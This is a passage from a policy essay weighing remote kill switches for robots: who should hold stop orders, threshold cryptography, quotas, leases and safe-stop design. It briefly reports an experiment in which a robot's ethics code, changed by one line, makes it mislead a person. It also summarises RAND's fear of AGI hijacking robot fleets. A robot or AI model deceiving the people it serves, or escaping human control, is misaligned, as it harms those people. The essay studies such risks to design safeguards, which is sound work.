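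Their paper is about monitoring, not kill switches, and some of it is speculative. The EU's member governments had already dropped the explicit scanning mandate from their version of the proposal, though Akalin and Giaretta think the remaining rules still push companies towards monitoring. Their argument applies most directly to a kill switch that relies on robots to report suspicious behaviour. An outsider who broke into that system could watch people at home as well as stop their robots. A switch that the holder uses only after a victim or witness makes a report doesn't need this monitoring.

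### How much risk does a kill switch add?

Defenders of a kill switch can reply that an outsider could already disable most connected robots by taking over their update channel. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* that flaws in several Ecovacs robot vacuums could let an attacker send malicious updates. Anderson and Fuloria noted that meters needed a key for software upgrades anyway, and that a faulty upgrade disabling 8 million of them would be catastrophic. A kill switch should therefore be judged by how much it adds to a risk that is already there. Removing the update channel would leave flaws unrepaired, which is why even the American ban on new foreign robots came with permission to keep updating existing ones.

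The reply succeeds if the manufacturer sends stop orders with the same keys, servers and staff as updates, and guards them as well as it did before adding the kill switch. Guarding them that well is hard. Most updates can wait a few days, so the company can keep the key offline, have several engineers approve each update and try it on a few hundred robots first. A stop order for a robot being used in a burglary may have to go out within minutes, even at night. If the company keeps its update key online to send such orders, the kill switch makes it easier for an outsider to steal the key and reprogram every robot.

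A separate key for stop orders avoids this but gives thieves a second target. Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance a year of obtaining the update key and a 2% chance of obtaining the stop key, which is less protected because staff use it every day. The chance that an outsider can stop the whole fleet rises from 1% to about 3% a year, but the chance that an outsider can reprogram it stays at 1%. That extra risk could be acceptable for a useful switch, as long as the stop key can only stop robots.

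The reply fails for robots whose owners can refuse updates or work offline, because a compulsory switch would expose those robots to an attack that can't reach them now. It would also stop owners from disconnecting their robots, which is their simplest defence. Makris and Finisterre advised people with a Go1 to take it off the network permanently, and Digital Trends suggested that Shark owners consider disconnecting their vacuums until the company fixed the flaw. A law against misuse could hardly allow disconnection, since a burglar would disconnect his robot too. Under an operating lease, a farmer who heard about a flaw in the switch would have to stay connected and hope for a quick repair, or disconnect and lose the use of the robot when the lease ran out.

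If an attacker used a flaw like the ones in Unitree's robots to take over thousands of humanoids, a fleet-wide kill switch might also be the fastest way to protect the people around them. But an attacker who controls all of a robot's software can make it ignore stop orders. The switch would then work only if it cut power to the motors through a separate circuit that the attacker couldn't reprogram, and few owners would know whether their robot had one.

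## Who should be able to give a stop order?

The holder of a kill switch might abuse it even if no outsider can steal it. A "kill switch law" like the one Turner describes would require AI systems to have a mechanism for safely interrupting them, but legislators would still have to decide who could use it. The table compares the candidates, based on rough judgements.

| Holder | Misuse it could stop | Abuse it invites | Speed |
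|---|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | Use by thieves, employees or hirers | Pressure on people who depend on a robot they don't own | Minutes |
| Manufacturer alone | Most reported misuse | Hold-up, and obedience to its home government | Minutes |
| Government alone | Most reported misuse, except its own | Pressure on opponents | Minutes to hours |
| Court, through the manufacturer | Mainly stalking, smuggling and other long-running crimes | Routine approval of weak requests, or the manufacturer acting without the court | Hours to days |
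| Independent body | Most reported misuse, including the state's | Capture through appointments or funding | Minutes, if staffed at night |
| Two of three holders | Most reported misuse | Abuse that two holders agree to or that somebody forces on them | That of the second holder to answer |
| Nobody | None remotely | None through a switch, though the update channel may remain | Police have to reach the robot |

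### Doctorow's case for the owner

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, is probably the best-known opponent of devices that overrule their owners. Doctorow (2012) argued in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* that nobody knows how to make a computer that runs every program except the one a regulator dislikes. The nearest thing is a computer with hidden software that its owner can't override. Skilled people soon break this software's controls and share the method, so it doesn't stop determined criminals, but anyone who hijacks it can secretly use it against the owner. Governments that rely on the software are also tempted to ban people from publishing its flaws.

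Craphound's *why i dont believe in robots* (2014) applies the same reasoning to robots. If the software on a general-purpose computer is what makes a machine a robot, regulating robots raises mostly the same problems as regulating computers.

His alternative uses a security chip that checks who signed a device's software before it starts. In what he calls the "lockdown" version, the device runs only software signed by parties the chip is already set to accept. In the "certainty" version, the owner chooses whom to trust, and the chip accurately reports what is running. The owner could then accept stop orders from the manufacturer, a neighbour or nobody, and would have a good chance of detecting a secret switch.

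Doctorow's point about broken locks is weaker for kill switches than for the copyright locks he had in mind. A copyright lock depends on a secret stored in the customer's device, where someone will eventually find it. A robot needs only the public key to check a stop order, so it contains no secret to find. An owner can still replace the software or cut the antenna, and if an easy method were published, even impulsive owners could do so. Kill switches would then interrupt a smaller share of crimes, but probably still some.

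A harder problem is that Doctorow is defending owners against companies and governments, while the victim of a burglary by robot is a third party. He accepts that people could plausibly want cars to run only government-certified software. He replies that people bent on mayhem would get around the restriction, and that a car should drive defensively instead of relying on every other car to drive safely. Householders can similarly protect themselves with locks and alarms, but a woman whose former partner sends a robot after her has fewer defences.

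Doctorow also recognised that owners and users can have conflicting interests, and he knew of no easy rule for settling them. This conflict matters more with robots than with office computers. If a man owns the robot that lifts his disabled wife out of bed, and only he controls the switch, he can leave her stranded in bed. By 2025, in Pluralistic's *The mad king's digital killswitch*, Doctorow was writing that the people who use a device should have the final say over how it works. That rule would protect the wife, but it wouldn't help against a burglar who uses his own robot.

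### Calo's case for open robots

In *Open Robotics*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2011) reaches a similar position by an economic argument. He calls a robot open if it has no set function, runs software from anyone and lets its owner change the hardware. He expects open robots to develop faster than single-purpose ones, as personal computers did, because thousands of outsiders can invent uses for them. But a company that risks a lawsuit over anything a customer does with its robot may prefer to sell a closed appliance.

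Calo therefore suggests that Congress protect makers of open robots from lawsuits when an injury results from how the customer used the robot, from somebody else's software or from altered hardware. The protection would cover unlawful uses too. A maker would remain liable for careless design, or when its own software caused harm on an unmodified robot. He bases the proposal on American laws that protect gun makers and websites from lawsuits over what their customers do. Robot owners could also carry insurance, at a price that reflects how much harm the robot could cause.

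A compulsory kill switch would be hard to combine with letting owners install any software they like and protecting manufacturers from liability. Owners could delete the switch unless it were a separate circuit that software can't reach. The switch would also undermine the reason for protecting manufacturers, which is that they don't control what customers do, because an injured person would ask why the company hadn't stopped the robot.

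Calo also cites an argument that internet providers who are liable for their users' conduct will censor too much, because they pay for their users' wrongdoing and get little of the benefit from everything else their users do. A robot maker that only crime victims could sue would have the same reason to stop too many robots.

The insurance proposal is aimed at accidents. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate crimes, so legislators would have to require policies to cover victims of these crimes if they wanted insurance to replace a kill switch. Even then, insurance would compensate victims for theft or injury but would not prevent it.

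### Companies, officials, judges and independent bodies

The best argument for giving the manufacturer the switch is that it can usually stop the robots already. Giving the switch to anyone else would add another party with that power. The manufacturer's engineers also know which models fall over when the motors lose power, and it can staff a control room all night.

A government may be able to order a manufacturer to disable its machines. Doctorow warns in Pluralistic that an American president could tell John Deere to lock the tractors in any other country, just as machines stolen from Ukraine were locked. Farmers would struggle to install different software, because trade agreements with the United States have spread laws against breaking digital locks.

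He cites Microsoft as a precedent, saying it cut off the email of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after American sanctions. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court. No president is known to have given Deere such an order, but Apple's removal of the Hong Kong protest app shows how readily a large company can give in to pressure. In 2026 he called for open and verifiable systems in agriculture, industry and transport, but admitted in Pluralistic that they would be hard to build.

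The argument for letting a government give stop orders is that it is accountable, since voters can remove ministers but not a foreign company's directors. The police also already have night staff, training in the use of force and a duty to protect the public. Most burglary victims would probably rather have a police officer than a customer service employee decide whether to stop a robot. But that officer may answer to a minister who wants a newspaper's robots stopped.

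A court could decide whether to stop a robot, and the manufacturer could then send the command. Unlike the manufacturer, a judge has no commercial interest in the decision and must look at evidence. Some countries have judges on call at night for urgent warrants, so a decision could take less than an hour. To keep the manufacturer from acting without the judge, engineers could design robots to reject any stop command not signed by both the court and the manufacturer.

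An independent body, set up somewhat like a central bank or an election commission, could also stop robots that the police were misusing. But it would tend to stop too many robots, because newspapers would blame it for a murder it failed to prevent, while few people would notice if a farmer lost two days' work to an unnecessary stop.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an international arrangement with some of the same problems. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants the world to have an "Off Switch", meaning the ability to halt dangerous AI development. They rate the risk that this switch would lock in something bad, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as medium. They rate the same risk as high for a project in which the US government controls AI development alone. These ratings are only their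 judgements, and they concern AI development, not robots. But even these strong advocates of a switch don't consider the risk low when many countries share control.

### How rarely must the holder abuse it?

In the illustrative fleet of 1,000,000 robots, the switch interrupts 30% of the 50 serious misuses a year, or 15. Suppose that each would have caused $200,000 of harm, and that human review removes every false alarm without slowing the holder down, which is generous to the switch. The saving is:

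15 × $200,000 = $3 million a year, or $3 per robot.

Now suppose the holder abuses the switch by stopping the whole fleet, and that this costs an average of $500 per robot. The loss is $500 million. The switch breaks even if the yearly chance of such abuse is:

$3 million ÷ $500 million = 0.6%, or about once in 167 years.

Few holders could credibly promise that. Access Now counted at least partial internet shutdowns in more than a quarter of the world's countries in 2024, and the Ukrainian army's satellite connections appear to have been deliberately restricted twice in just over four years.

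A holder could also cancel the whole benefit through smaller abuses that never make the news. Wrongly stopping 6,000 robots a year, 0.6% of the fleet, would also cost $3 million.

The result depends heavily on invented figures. If the average misuse caused $1 million of harm, the break-even chance would rise from 0.6% to 3%. If people came to depend on robots so much that a fleet-wide stop cost $5,000 per robot, the break-even chance would fall to 0.06%. So as robots become more useful, society can tolerate less risk that the switch will be abused, unless misuse by owners grows just as fast. The calculation also leaves out political harm, such as a coup that succeeds because the robots stopped, and the benefit of crimes that the switch deters.

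These figures support having no remote switch at all. In this fleet, doing without one costs only $3 per robot a year, and nobody can then use a switch to stop a million robots. But this advantage disappears if the manufacturer can still stop them all with an update. To get the benefit, owners would need something like Doctorow's "certainty", with the power to refuse updates and a way to check what their robots are running.

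### What changes when holders have to agree

Threshold authorisation makes abuse less likely by requiring several holders to approve each order. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance a year of capture, meaning that somebody who would abuse the switch gains control of that holder's approval, for example through a bribe, a threat, a stolen key or a change of leadership. Suppose also that each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, and that the holders are independent.

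If a stop order requires two of three holders to agree, an abuser needs to capture at least two. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being captured, the chance that exactly two are captured is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.71%, and the chance that all three are captured is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.01%. The total is about 0.7%. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the same method gives a 2.8% chance that at least two are unavailable and nobody can stop the robot.

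The table also gives the financial effect on the illustrative fleet, under the pessimistic assumption that every successful capture leads to one fleet-wide stop.

| Approval needed from | Yearly chance of capture | Chance of being unavailable | Expected yearly loss from abuse | Yearly saving from interrupted crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% | $25 million | $2.7 million |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% | $71 million | $3.0 million |
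| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | $3.6 million | $2.9 million |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% | $0.06 million | $2.2 million |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% | $0.6 million | $3.0 million |

Letting any one of three holders stop a robot is the worst arrangement, because each extra holder is another person to bribe. A country gets this arrangement by default if the manufacturer, the police and a ministry each have their own key. Requiring two of the three to agree comes close to breaking even, and would be worth having if only half of the captures led to a fleet-wide stop. A single holder would be worth having only if fewer than about one capture in nine led to such a stop.

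Requiring all three to approve a stop order is worthwhile here because abuse does so much more harm than crime, but the switch then fails more than a quarter of the time. A similar failure occurred in 2025, when the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election whose results could be decrypted only with the keys of all three trustees. One trustee lost his key, so the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It repeated the vote and will now require only two of three keys, according to heise online's *WTF*.

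Requiring three of five holders to agree to a stop order does better on both counts than requiring two of three, but a country then has to find five independent holders instead of three.

With operating leases, the holders approve renewals instead of stops, so requiring more approvals makes it easier to stop the fleet. If all three holders must approve each renewal, any one of them can stop the fleet by refusing, and a single lost key stops it by accident. If any one can renew, the fleet stops only when all three refuse or fail. That protects honest owners well, but a single corrupt holder could keep a burglar's robot running.

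### How several holders share one key

The simplest method is to give each holder a separate key and have the robot count valid signatures. Engineers can also divide one key, which is a secret number, into shares. To let any two of three people recover the number, they draw a straight line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at that number. If the secret is 7, the line might pass through 11, 15 and 19 at positions 1, 2 and 3, and each person gets one of these points. Any two people can use their points to draw the line and find the 7, but one person's point could lie on a line through any secret. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point gives no clue to the secret.

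Recombining the shares for every order would leave the whole key on one computer, ready to steal. Threshold signatures avoid this. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a project page from the American standards institute, explains that the secret stays divided even during the calculation. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method. For a kill switch, it would work like this:

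1. At the start, the holders create one public key, which goes into every robot, and each holder gets a share of the matching secret key.
2. When somebody proposes an order to stop a particular robot, two holders read it and approve it. Each then generates fresh random numbers and publishes values calculated from them.
3. Each holder combines their share, their random numbers and the text of the order into a partial signature. It is not enough to stop a robot, and it can't be used for a different order.
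4. A coordinating computer combines the partial signatures into a complete one, and the robot checks it with the public key.

The coordinating computer stores no secrets, so an intruder there could block an order but not forge one. The result looks like one signer's ordinary signature, and one version works with a signature check already in common use, so many robots would need little new software. But the signature doesn't show which holders approved the order. For owners to know whom to sue, the holders must also keep a record of who approved it, or the robots must count separate signatures from the holders instead.

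If one person creates the key and hands out the shares, that person has seen the whole key. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly.

Connolly and colleagues also warn signers to check what they are signing. Two holders add no protection if their computers automatically approve whatever the police send. A powerful quantum computer could break the method, which matters for a robot that may work for ten years. NIST (2026) is still collecting threshold methods as reference material, so official recommendations may take a while.

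### The internet's root key

The internet's naming system, which turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address, has relied since 2010 on a master key that no one person can use alone. The key lets computers check whether an answer from the system is genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to be present whenever the operator uses it. The officers must come from separate organisations unaffiliated with the companies that run the system. The policy prints the PIN for all their smartcards, 11223344, so the protection comes from bringing three people and their cards together in a guarded room.

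The officers share control by unlocking a complete key inside a tamper-resistant device that is never connected to a network, so this is not a threshold signature. The operator does divide another key, which protects the backups, into seven shares, and recovering it takes five of them. Outsiders attend the signing ceremonies to maintain public trust, as one of them explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

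The root key shows that people from different organisations can share control of something important for many years, but not that they can act quickly. The policy requires the operator to be able to arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is too slow to stop a robot being used in a burglary. Holders of a kill switch would have to sign online at any hour, with less physical protection for their shares of the key.

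### When one government can reach every holder

The 0.7% for two of three assumes that capturing one holder makes it no easier to capture another. Suppose instead that one government has a 2% chance a year of coercing all three at once, in addition to the separate risks. The chance of abuse becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = 2.7%.

That makes abuse nearly four times as likely as before and raises the expected loss to about $14 million a year, far more than the switch saves. Requiring all three holders to agree only lowers the chance of abuse to 2.0%. Requiring three of five to agree would make it 2.1% if the government could coerce all five. No threshold can bring it below 2% while one government can coerce every holder.

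A manufacturer and its home government are therefore a poor choice for two of the three holders. Holders can also have a weakness in common without knowing it. If they all keep their shares with the same cloud company, or use signing software with the same flaw, a single break-in could capture every share.

Placing a holder abroad helps only if the holders at home are too few to issue a stop order by themselves. If an order needs two of three holders, one foreign holder isn't enough, because the government can coerce the two domestic ones. Two would have to be abroad, or the order would have to require all three. If an order needs three of five, no more than two could be in the country. The government could then stop a burglar's robot only with the consent of a holder abroad, which few large countries would accept. Small countries that import all their robots are already in a worse position,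 because a foreign manufacturer can stop the robots without asking them.

### Emergencies

Requiring more holders to agree delays a stop order. Suppose that one night the three holders would answer after 5, 15 and 40 minutes. An order that needs only one of them goes out after 5 minutes, one that needs two after 15, and one that needs all three after 40. Many burglaries would be over before the second holder answered.

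One compromise is to let a single holder stop one robot for an hour, after which it restarts unless a second holder has confirmed the order. This would allow a quick response to a burglary or an assault in progress, and an honest owner whose robot was wrongly stopped would lose little. It is safe only if the robots also limit how many machines one holder can stop this way. Otherwise, a captured holder could stop the whole fleet for an hour at a time.

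The holders may also all become unavailable at once. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes how the pandemic disrupted the root key's ceremonies in 2021, when people had to attend remotely instead of in person. In April 2020, IANA had added a precaution that lets the operator produce signatures further ahead than usual, and lock them away until they are due, if it fears it won't be able to hold future ceremonies. Both organisations involved in the signing have to consent, and their executives have to approve.

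For robots, the holders could likewise sign lease renewals or restart orders in advance, since a thief could use them only to keep robots working. Stop orders signed in advance would be far more dangerous to store.

An emergency rule should not lower the number of approvals needed for a large stop when some holders can't be reached. Otherwise a plotter could arrest two holders, declare them unavailable and use a third to order the stop. Failing to stop robots during a real emergency could also be terrible, but if any three of five holders can approve a stop, someone would have to disable three of them to cause that failure.

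### Who appoints the holders

Dividing the power among three holders achieves little for most purposes if one president appoints all three and can dismiss them. A country could instead have judges choose one, a parliamentary committee with an opposition majority choose another, and organisations of robot owners choose the third. The third holder should also represent people who depend on robots for care, because they would suffer most from a false stop and have the strongest reason to refuse a weak request. Long, staggered terms would keep one government from replacing all three holders at once.

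A government can take away a body's independence by changing who chooses its members. In 2017 Poland's governing party changed the law so that parliament, instead of other judges, chose most members of the council that nominates judges. If that council had been choosing the holder of a kill switch, the governing party would have gained influence over the switch without changing the law on robots. The rules for appointing holders therefore need at least as much protection as the key. Even the root key's officers, who come from outside organisations, are on a list maintained by the operator's own security staff.

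Replacing the holders is also slow, because those who leave may keep copies of their shares. The remaining holders can issue new shares of the same key, but enough former holders acting together could still use the old ones. The only sure way to prevent this is to install a new public key on the robots and have them reject the old one.

The operator of the root key generated its latest replacement in 2024 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went as planned, though some systems were affected, and that the old key will be revoked in January 2027. The first such change came a year late, in 2018, because Wessels, Arends and their colleagues had seen signs that some computers hadn't learned the new key. Robots would have the same problem. A robot switched off for two years would still obey the former key holders when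 somebody turned it on.

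## What should a stop order be able to do?

Even well-chosen holders may sign an order they shouldn't, or lose their keys to someone who would misuse them. The harm then depends on which orders the robots accept. An order that can permanently stop every robot in the country is far more dangerous than one that can stop a single robot until morning, and the narrower order is usually enough to deal with a burglary.

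### How many robots, and how often

In the illustrative fleet of 1,000,000 robots, a fleet-wide stop costs $500 per robot, or $500 million. If robots accept only orders that reach at most 1,000 of them, one abuse costs $500,000. The switch saves about $3 million a year by interrupting crimes, so with this limit it would break even at six abuses a year, compared with one every 167 years without it.

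Each robot can enforce this limit itself. Every order lists the identifiers of the robots it applies to, and a robot rejects any order that lists more than 1,000 or uses "all" instead of a list.

A holder could get around a limit on the number of robots per order by sending 1,000 orders for 1,000 robots each, which a computer could sign in seconds. No robot can prevent this alone, because it has no record of how many others have stopped. The device that stores the key could keep count and refuse to sign more than a set number of stops a week, but a thief who copied the key could sign orders that the device doesn't count. A safer design would have robots obey an order only with proof that an independent register has accepted it, and the register would stop accepting orders once the week's quota ran out.

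The quota could be low. With human review of each alarm, the holder in the illustrative fleet sends about 30 orders a year for real misuses and 365 by mistake, or fewer than eight a week in total. A quota of 20 robots a week would seldom delay a justified order. A corrupt holder who used the full quota every week would stop 1,040 robots a year, at a cost of $520,000.

A quota does little against targeted abuse, since 20 robots could be all that a small newspaper owns. It also makes the switch useless against a private army of 100,000 humanoids. To protect itself from such an army, a country needs a separate kind of order for large stops, with more approvals and a key that stays offline. This order brings back the risk of a fleet-wide stop, so the holders of the offline key would have to guard it much better than the everyday one.

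### How long a stop lasts

Most stop orders should expire within hours, and only a court should be able to approve a long stop. An hour or two is often enough for the police to reach a burglary, but a stalking case may need a stop that lasts until a judge has heard both sides. If a stopped robot costs its owner $80 a day, a false stop of one hour costs about $3, while one that lasts until the owner wins an appeal 60 days later costs $4,800.

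A robot can record its past stops, so it can also enforce a limit on repeated ones. For example, it might reject any order without a court's signature that would keep it stopped for a total of more than 72 hours in 30 days. This would prevent back-to-back orders of the kind India's internet shutdown rules allow. The robot would need a clock that neither side can change, because a burglar would set it forward to end the stop early and a corrupt switch holder would set it back to prolong it.

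When a stop order expires, the robot shouldn't restart by itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, generally requires a deliberate action to restart a machine after any stoppage, with an exception for automatic machines that can restart without creating a hazard. Likewise, the end of a stop should allow someone beside the robot to restart it. If the police haven't found the burglar by then, he may be the one who does so, which is a drawback of short stops.

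### Public logs and notice to the owner

A public log could record when each order went out, who signed it, on what legal ground, for how many robots and for how long. Robots could reject any order without a receipt from the log. Web browsers such as Chrome do something similar with the certificates that identify websites. Google's engineers developed that system after hackers broke into a Dutch company and issued false certificates in 2011.

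A log can't prevent abuse, but it makes abuse hard to hide or to blame on somebody else. When Ukraine's drones lost their satellite connections in October 2026, American officials and SpaceX could each blame the other. A log would at least have shown whose key authorised the limits.

Publishing owners' names would expose innocent people to suspicion, so the log could list a scrambled code that only the owner can match to the robot. The robot's screen should keep working during a stop and show the owner the order. If a robot stops and the log has no matching entry, the cause is either a fault or a hidden lock like those researchers found in the Polish trains. The owner then knows to call a technician, and perhaps a lawyer if there is a hidden lock.

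### Orders or leases

In the illustrative fleet, 10 of the 40 misuses that somebody notices continue because a stop order can't reach the robot. A 24-hour operating lease would eventually stop those robots, but too late to interrupt a burglary or an assault. If half of the ten misuses are stalking or smuggling, the lease would interrupt five more crimes a year and, at $200,000 per crime, save $1 million a year.

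But if a server failure outlasted the lease by one day, a million idle robots would cost their owners $80 million. The lease is therefore worth having only if such failures happen less than once in 80 years, and no internet service has existed for that long.

A lease also gets around the limit on how many robots an order can stop. A robot can count the identifiers on an order, but the holder can stop a leased fleet without sending any order, by not renewing the lease.

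A court could instead impose a lease on particular people, such as someone under a restraining order for stalking. They would have to keep their robots connected, much as some offenders have to wear an electronic tag. Everyone else's robots would run until they received a stop order. This would miss first offenders, but a server failure would stop only a few robots.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, considered a lease that depends on the robot's software. They had programmed a small humanoid to help a second robot, which stood in for a person, choose the correct one of two buttons. The helper predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either one. It then gave each action a score, *q*, based on how good the result would be for the person (*q*ₕ) or for itself (*q*ₑ):

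- With *q* = *q*ₕ, it waved its arms to point out the correct button whenever the person headed for the wrong one.
- With *q* = *q*ₑ, it ignored the person and went to the correct button itself.
- With *q* = −*q*ₕ, it pointed the person to the wrong button.

The three versions differed by only one line of code. Because an ethical robot is so easy to corrupt, Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that robots could be required to authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server, and be disabled if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse would take laws as well as engineering.

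Their doubt seems justified. An altered robot could send the server the same answer as an unaltered one, unless a tamper-resistant chip reports what software is running. An unaltered robot could also carry a stolen television out of a house without breaking any of its rules. And the server's operator would have more power than the holder of an ordinary lease, because it could decide which rules are acceptable and disable the robot of an owner who had removed an unfair lock.

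### When the holder goes bankrupt

Owners have to be able to renew a lease even after the company that renews it shuts down, and they shouldn't have to depend on a last-minute rescue like the one Moxie's maker offered. One solution is escrow, in which the company gives a third party what owners would need, and the third party releases it under conditions agreed in advance.

Depositing the company's secret key would give the third party power over the whole fleet and create another place to steal the key from. It would be safer to deposit a separate message for each robot, signed at the factory, that permanently removes its need for a lease. Somebody who stole one of these messages could free one robot but couldn't stop any. The third party would also need to be able to renew leases for a few weeks, or robots with 24-hour leases would stand idle during any legal dispute over whether the company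 had failed.

Robots freed from the switch would include some owned by burglars, so a government might prefer to transfer the switch to another holder. That would preserve the power to stop misuse, but owners would again depend on someone they hadn't chosen.

The robots would also need somebody to repair their software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer to warn its users before it closes down. It also encourages companies to consider releasing their source code when they stop supporting a product. It doesn't require them to deposit keys or keep anything working.

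### Stopping without driving or rewriting

None of these limits restrains a holder who also controls the update channel, because an update could remove the limit of 1,000 or immobilise the robots without a log entry. The power to stop robots therefore has to be separate from the power to update them or drive them remotely.

The stop function is best kept physically separate from the software that controls the robot. A small circuit with its own key would check stop orders and control the power to the motors, and ordinary updates couldn't change it. Someone who stole its key could stop robots but not steer or reprogram them. The circuit can't keep a humanoid balanced, so it would first signal the main software to stop safely and cut the power only if that took too long.

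The manufacturer could still immobilise the robots through the update channel, so updates need limits too. Rules could give owners the right to refuse updates, require an independent body to inspect and sign each one, and make manufacturers release them gradually. At 50,000 robots a day, an update would take 20 days to reach the whole illustrative fleet. If the company noticed a fault after 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did, the faulty update would have reached only about 2,700 robots. But an urgent security fix would also take 20 days to reach the last robots, and in that time attackers could study it to find the flaw it corrects. Owners should therefore be able to ask for an update early.

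### What a safe stop requires

Suppose a stop order arrives when a robot has lifted a patient halfway out of bed. If the motors lose power, the patient may fall. Brakes that lock when the power goes off would hold her up but leave her hanging. The robot should finish the lift or lower her back onto the bed, whichever is quicker, and then take no more tasks. If it can do neither, it should hold her, sound an alarm and let a carer move its arms by hand.

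A robot carrying a pan of hot oil shouldn't freeze when ordered to stop, because a child could walk into the pan. It needs working cameras and perhaps half a minute to find a stable surface out of reach, put the pan down and turn off the cooker. A delivery robot on a pedestrian crossing should finish crossing. A driverless car should leave the traffic lane and let its passengers out, because stopping in the lane could cause a collision or block an ambulance.

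The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses part of this. Its rule against dropping a load applies when either the power or the connection fails, and an emergency stop must trigger or allow protective movements where necessary. An engineer still has to decide which movements each task needs.

A burglar could evade a safe stop by making his robot carry something dangerous to drop, so that it never reached a state in which it could stop. To prevent this, the robot could stand still after, say, two minutes, still holding its load. During an assault even a few seconds matter, so the holder may also need to be able to cut the motors at once. Before the holder chooses which stop to order, the robot should send a short message, such as "carrying a person", which would reveal much less about a home than video would.

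### RAND's nine proposals

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, are mainly worried about hijacking. They fear that an enemy could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, to take over millions of robots. They give nine examples of rules that a government could consider:

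- Ban AGI from the software that controls moving robots, and use AI specialised for navigation and the task instead.
- Ban AGI from building or downloading such software without a human's direct approval and supervision.
- Block wireless signals to robots, except from authorised controllers. Passengers in a driverless car could still have a connection that is separate from the car's own systems.
- Limit a robot's speed, range of motion and strength where its work allows, so that a care robot can't pinch a patient, for example.
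- Allow software updates only while the robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.
- Give authorised people a secure wireless link for directing robots away from hazards, as air traffic controllers direct pilots. They could also use it for "overwatch", taking control of robots that malfunction, wander near hazards or fall to a hijacker.
- Require receivers that respond to local "keep-away" signals, for example from an oil refinery.
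- Require receivers and software for a safe shutdown. The robot's first priority would be to avoid people, then to avoid critical infrastructure, and then to reach a safe area and wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land would have to crash where it risked neither lives nor critical infrastructure.
- Require a beacon that announces the robot's location and status to people, robots and overwatch systems nearby.

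The paper gives no cost in dollars. The main drawback it describes is lost usefulness, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it valuable. Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, broad restrictions that wouldn't hurt the economy. They also expect enforcement to be difficult. Criminals could build robots that break the rules, legitimate companies could follow the wording of the rules while evading their purpose, and inspectors might be unable to keep up with the number of robots. Vermeer and colleagues still want governments to start now, while designs are relatively cheap to change.

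Some of the proposals would make abuse easier. Overwatch is a form of remote driving, so a corrupt controller could do much more with it than with a stop order. The proposal also leaves open who would authorise the controllers. Wired updates would make it harder for an outsider to reprogram a robot while it is working. But the manufacturer could still send a harmful update through the charging stations, and most robots would probably plug in within a day or so. If a robot had to install every update before it could charge, an owner who refused one would lose the use of the robot, as under a lease.

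The shutdown priorities suit drones and vehicles better than care robots. A robot that is holding a patient can't begin by avoiding people.

Keep-away signals are more promising against misuse than the paper's refinery example suggests. A woman whose former partner sends a robot after her could carry a transmitter that keeps it away, without waiting for a remote switch holder to act. The transmitter would work only at short range, so nobody could use it to stop a fleet. But a burglar could use one to drive off a robot guarding a house, so owners would need a way to exempt robots on their own property.

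### Limits inside the robot

A robot can also have built-in limits on where it goes or what it does. These work without a connection and can prevent a crime instead of interrupting it. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, has the longest experience with such limits, having introduced restricted zones in 2013. Fortune (2015) described how a DJI drone compared its satellite position with a map and would not fly into a restricted area.

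DJI (2025) ended this enforcement in the United States on 13 January 2025, after similar changes in Britain and several EU countries the year before. Pilots who install the update see a warning where the drone would previously have refused to fly. DJI argued that the operator is ultimately responsible, and that authorities can now enforce the rules more easily because drones broadcast their identity. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) called the decision somewhat surprising, since drones were interfering with the response to the Los Angeles wildfires and the company faced a possible American ban.

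The restricted zones had covered places such as airports and prisons. DJI says it designed them to prevent accidental entry, and it gave no figures on how many deliberate flights they had stopped. But the company that writes the updates can evidently remove a built-in limit whenever it chooses.

That company could also add restricted zones. A zone around a demonstration would keep out a newspaper's robots, and one covering a whole country would amount to a fleet-wide stop. Restricted zones therefore need the same limits and public record as stop orders.

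Limits on tasks are harder to define than limits on places. Software can recognise an airport from its coordinates, but forcing a door may be part of a burglary or a rescue. Physical limits are more reliable, because no update can make a small motor stronger. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and they recommend giving a robot only the abilities its job needs. This protects people from the owner, whoever holds the switch and any thief. It can't make every robot harmless, because a robot strong enough to lift a patient can also injure her.

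### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its rules on stopping are mainly about accidents:

- A stop control must take priority over the start controls, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received the command.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard.
- Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a remote supervisory function, it must not be able to operate while that function is inactive.

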